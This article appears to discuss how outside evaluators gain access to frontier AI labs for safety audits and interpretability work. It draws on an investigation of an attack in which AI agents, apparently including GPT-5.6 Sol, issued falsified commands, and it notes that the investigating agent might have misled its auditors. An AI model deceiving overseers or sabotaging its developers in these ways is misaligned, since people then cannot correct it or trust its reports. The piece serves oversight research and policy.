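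### What more time revealed

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and later received about 200 more, but they didn't get the full contents of the message board until late on the final day. In their first draft, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

On the second visit, the investigators checked how complete their data was by picking 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators could then identify the likely author of 99 out of 100 messages. They discovered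 the falsified commands only on this visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them.

An institute with three days to test a model could have the same problem if it relied on transcripts or activations that the developer had selected. Even an honest selection can leave out the most important cases, and checking it takes time.

The investigators' speed also depended on how many tokens a minute OpenAI let them process with its models. OpenAI raised this limit from 40 million to 400 million by the third visit. If the transcripts averaged 3 million tokens, searching all of them for 12 kinds of behaviour would take almost 20 hours at the first limit and two hours at the last.

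The three investigators had only six days, so they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. They still thought the investigation would have been impossible in the available time without AI help. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a fuller inquiry, which would include looking for causes in training, could take weeks or months.

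### What the companies have agreed since September

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar pledge. He promised "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

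Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company is creating three tiers of access, with METR at the top and the biosecurity group SecureBio at the bottom. OpenAI announced its own arrangements with four organisations on 16 November, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length.

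| Evaluator and host | Subject | Team or length | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people | Company laptops, office space, and internal systems similar to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | One review at a time so far | Limited information; needs approval to publish |
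| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, some staff |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Interpretability researchers | Goodfire's own platform, used on OpenAI's models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
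| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results |

Apollo's project had no known start date when The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reported on it. None of the evaluators the two companies have named is a government institute.

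Goodfire's project is the only one in the table explicitly about interpretability. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Apollo will have checkpoints and computing power, which would be enough to record activations if OpenAI permitted it, but the access terms that thezvi quotes for Apollo don't mention activations.

It is less clear what METR could do at Anthropic. Reuters reports that model architecture is off limits. However, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists architecture among the details that Anthropic may remove from METR's reports, which could mean that METR can see it but not publish it. Circuit tracing requires knowing how a model's layers are connected, so if METR can't see the architecture, it would have to rely on tools that Anthropic built and ran.

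### Why staying longer makes interpretability cheaper

Evaluators who stay can spread a tool's fixed cost over several checkpoints. If building the tool costs F and updating it for each later checkpoint costs u, the average cost over c checkpoints is

(F + (c − 1) × u) / c

The large SAE described earlier takes about 93,000 GPU-hours to build and perhaps 9,300 to update. Building it for one checkpoint and updating it for five more would average about 23,000 GPU-hours per checkpoint, a quarter of what building a new SAE each time would take. A new base model would need a new SAE, but evaluators already on site could start building it during training, months before a testing window opened.

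Evaluators working on site would also avoid moving the activations, which could stay on the developer's disks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a secure on-site environment among its protocols, so evaluators there are already meant to work with sensitive material where it is kept.

Evaluators also need a fixed amount of time to learn how a developer's systems work, however long their access lasts. Wijk and colleagues didn't realize until their third visit that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was part of an agent's name and not a stage of a project. If learning a developer's tools takes ten working days, a three-day window is too short, but evaluators with four months would have about 75 working days left. Apollo's six people would then have about 450 person-days, compared with 18 for the whole Hugging Face investigation.

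Government institutes could benefit from a resident team of outside evaluators even if none of their own staff worked on the developer's premises. Between releases, the team could test the developer's probes and SAEs on models with planted behaviours and measure how often these tools give wrong answers. If the developer allowed the team to share the results, an institute could spend less of its short testing window checking the tools and more using them.

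### Independence, redactions and staff

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and some of those evaluators have business with them. Anthropic has named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, though Anthropic would still choose which nonprofits take part.

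Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. At OpenAI, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation with someone it hasn't approved in advance, and they have no access to the internal messaging system. OpenAI told NPR, in a statement published by Boise State Public Radio, that evaluators could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen these relationships. In October, however, it fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whatever the reason, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious.

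OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Redactions could do more damage to an interpretability report, because a developer may treat the number of layers, the size of an SAE and the training data as trade secrets, and other researchers would need such details to judge or repeat the work. METR's terms at Anthropic offer some protection, since Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

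There are also very few evaluators. METR alone is working with both companies. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. That is a good reason not to treat their work as a full audit, but six specialists could make real progress on a narrower job, such as finding out how reliable one developer's lie-detection probes are.

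The hardest problem is that developers can withdraw the invitation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they considered this while editing their report, because they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They stand by their conclusions, but an institute that needed a developer's goodwill to work on its premises might be tempted to soften its findings.

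### What the Accord and the law would add

Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger mandatory reporting. California's SB 53 covers only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents", so the outside investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. According to CNBC, it encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but that wording doesn't guarantee the auditor any number of days or access to activations. OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, linked its November agreements to the Accord, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. An auditor could assess many of those controls by reading documents and interviewing staff,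 without examining a model's activations.

Legislation could make access less dependent on developers' goodwill. Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier AI companies. For interpretability, a bill such as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would help only if it guaranteed auditors a minimum period with the model and access to its internals before release.

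### Reading activations from a distance

A developer could also let evaluators examine activations through a remote interface. OpenAI already had part of what this requires when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, and it gave METR remote access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought. Even working remotely, METR was not fully independent, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

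With a white-box interface, the developer's server would automatically return activations or probe scores for any transcript an evaluator sent. The evaluator could also specify a direction in the model's activations to suppress and receive the model's altered answer. Larger jobs, such as training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), would run on the developer's computers, and the evaluator would receive only the results.

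Developers still have reason to worry about what activations reveal. A language model gets its next-token scores, z, by multiplying its final activations, h, by a matrix of weights, U:

z = U h

If the interface returned both h and z for enough different tokens, an outsider could calculate U. The example model has 16,384 activations per layer, so 16,384 suitable tokens would be enough. Averaging over each transcript would not prevent this, because the averages obey the same equation, but the 3,000 averaged transcripts in the earlier probe example would be too few to determine U. The developer could prevent this calculation by withholding either the final activations or the scores. It would also have to limit other combinations of requests, since several neighbouring layers together could reveal more than any one of them.

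Remote access would suit an institute that wanted to run a probe it had already prepared, because several institutes could use the same interface at once without moving staff. It would be less suitable for an open-ended search. Goyal and colleagues point out that in Anthropic's hidden-objective game, the team with only ordinary remote access failed, while a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded. Since the successful team had both, the game doesn't show whether access to activations alone would have been enough.

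An institute working remotely could check the activations it receives by sending some transcripts twice under different names and comparing the results, but this would reveal only errors that differ between the two submissions. An evaluator on the developer's premises with access to the source code could check how the server produces the activations, then confirm that remote users receive the same ones.
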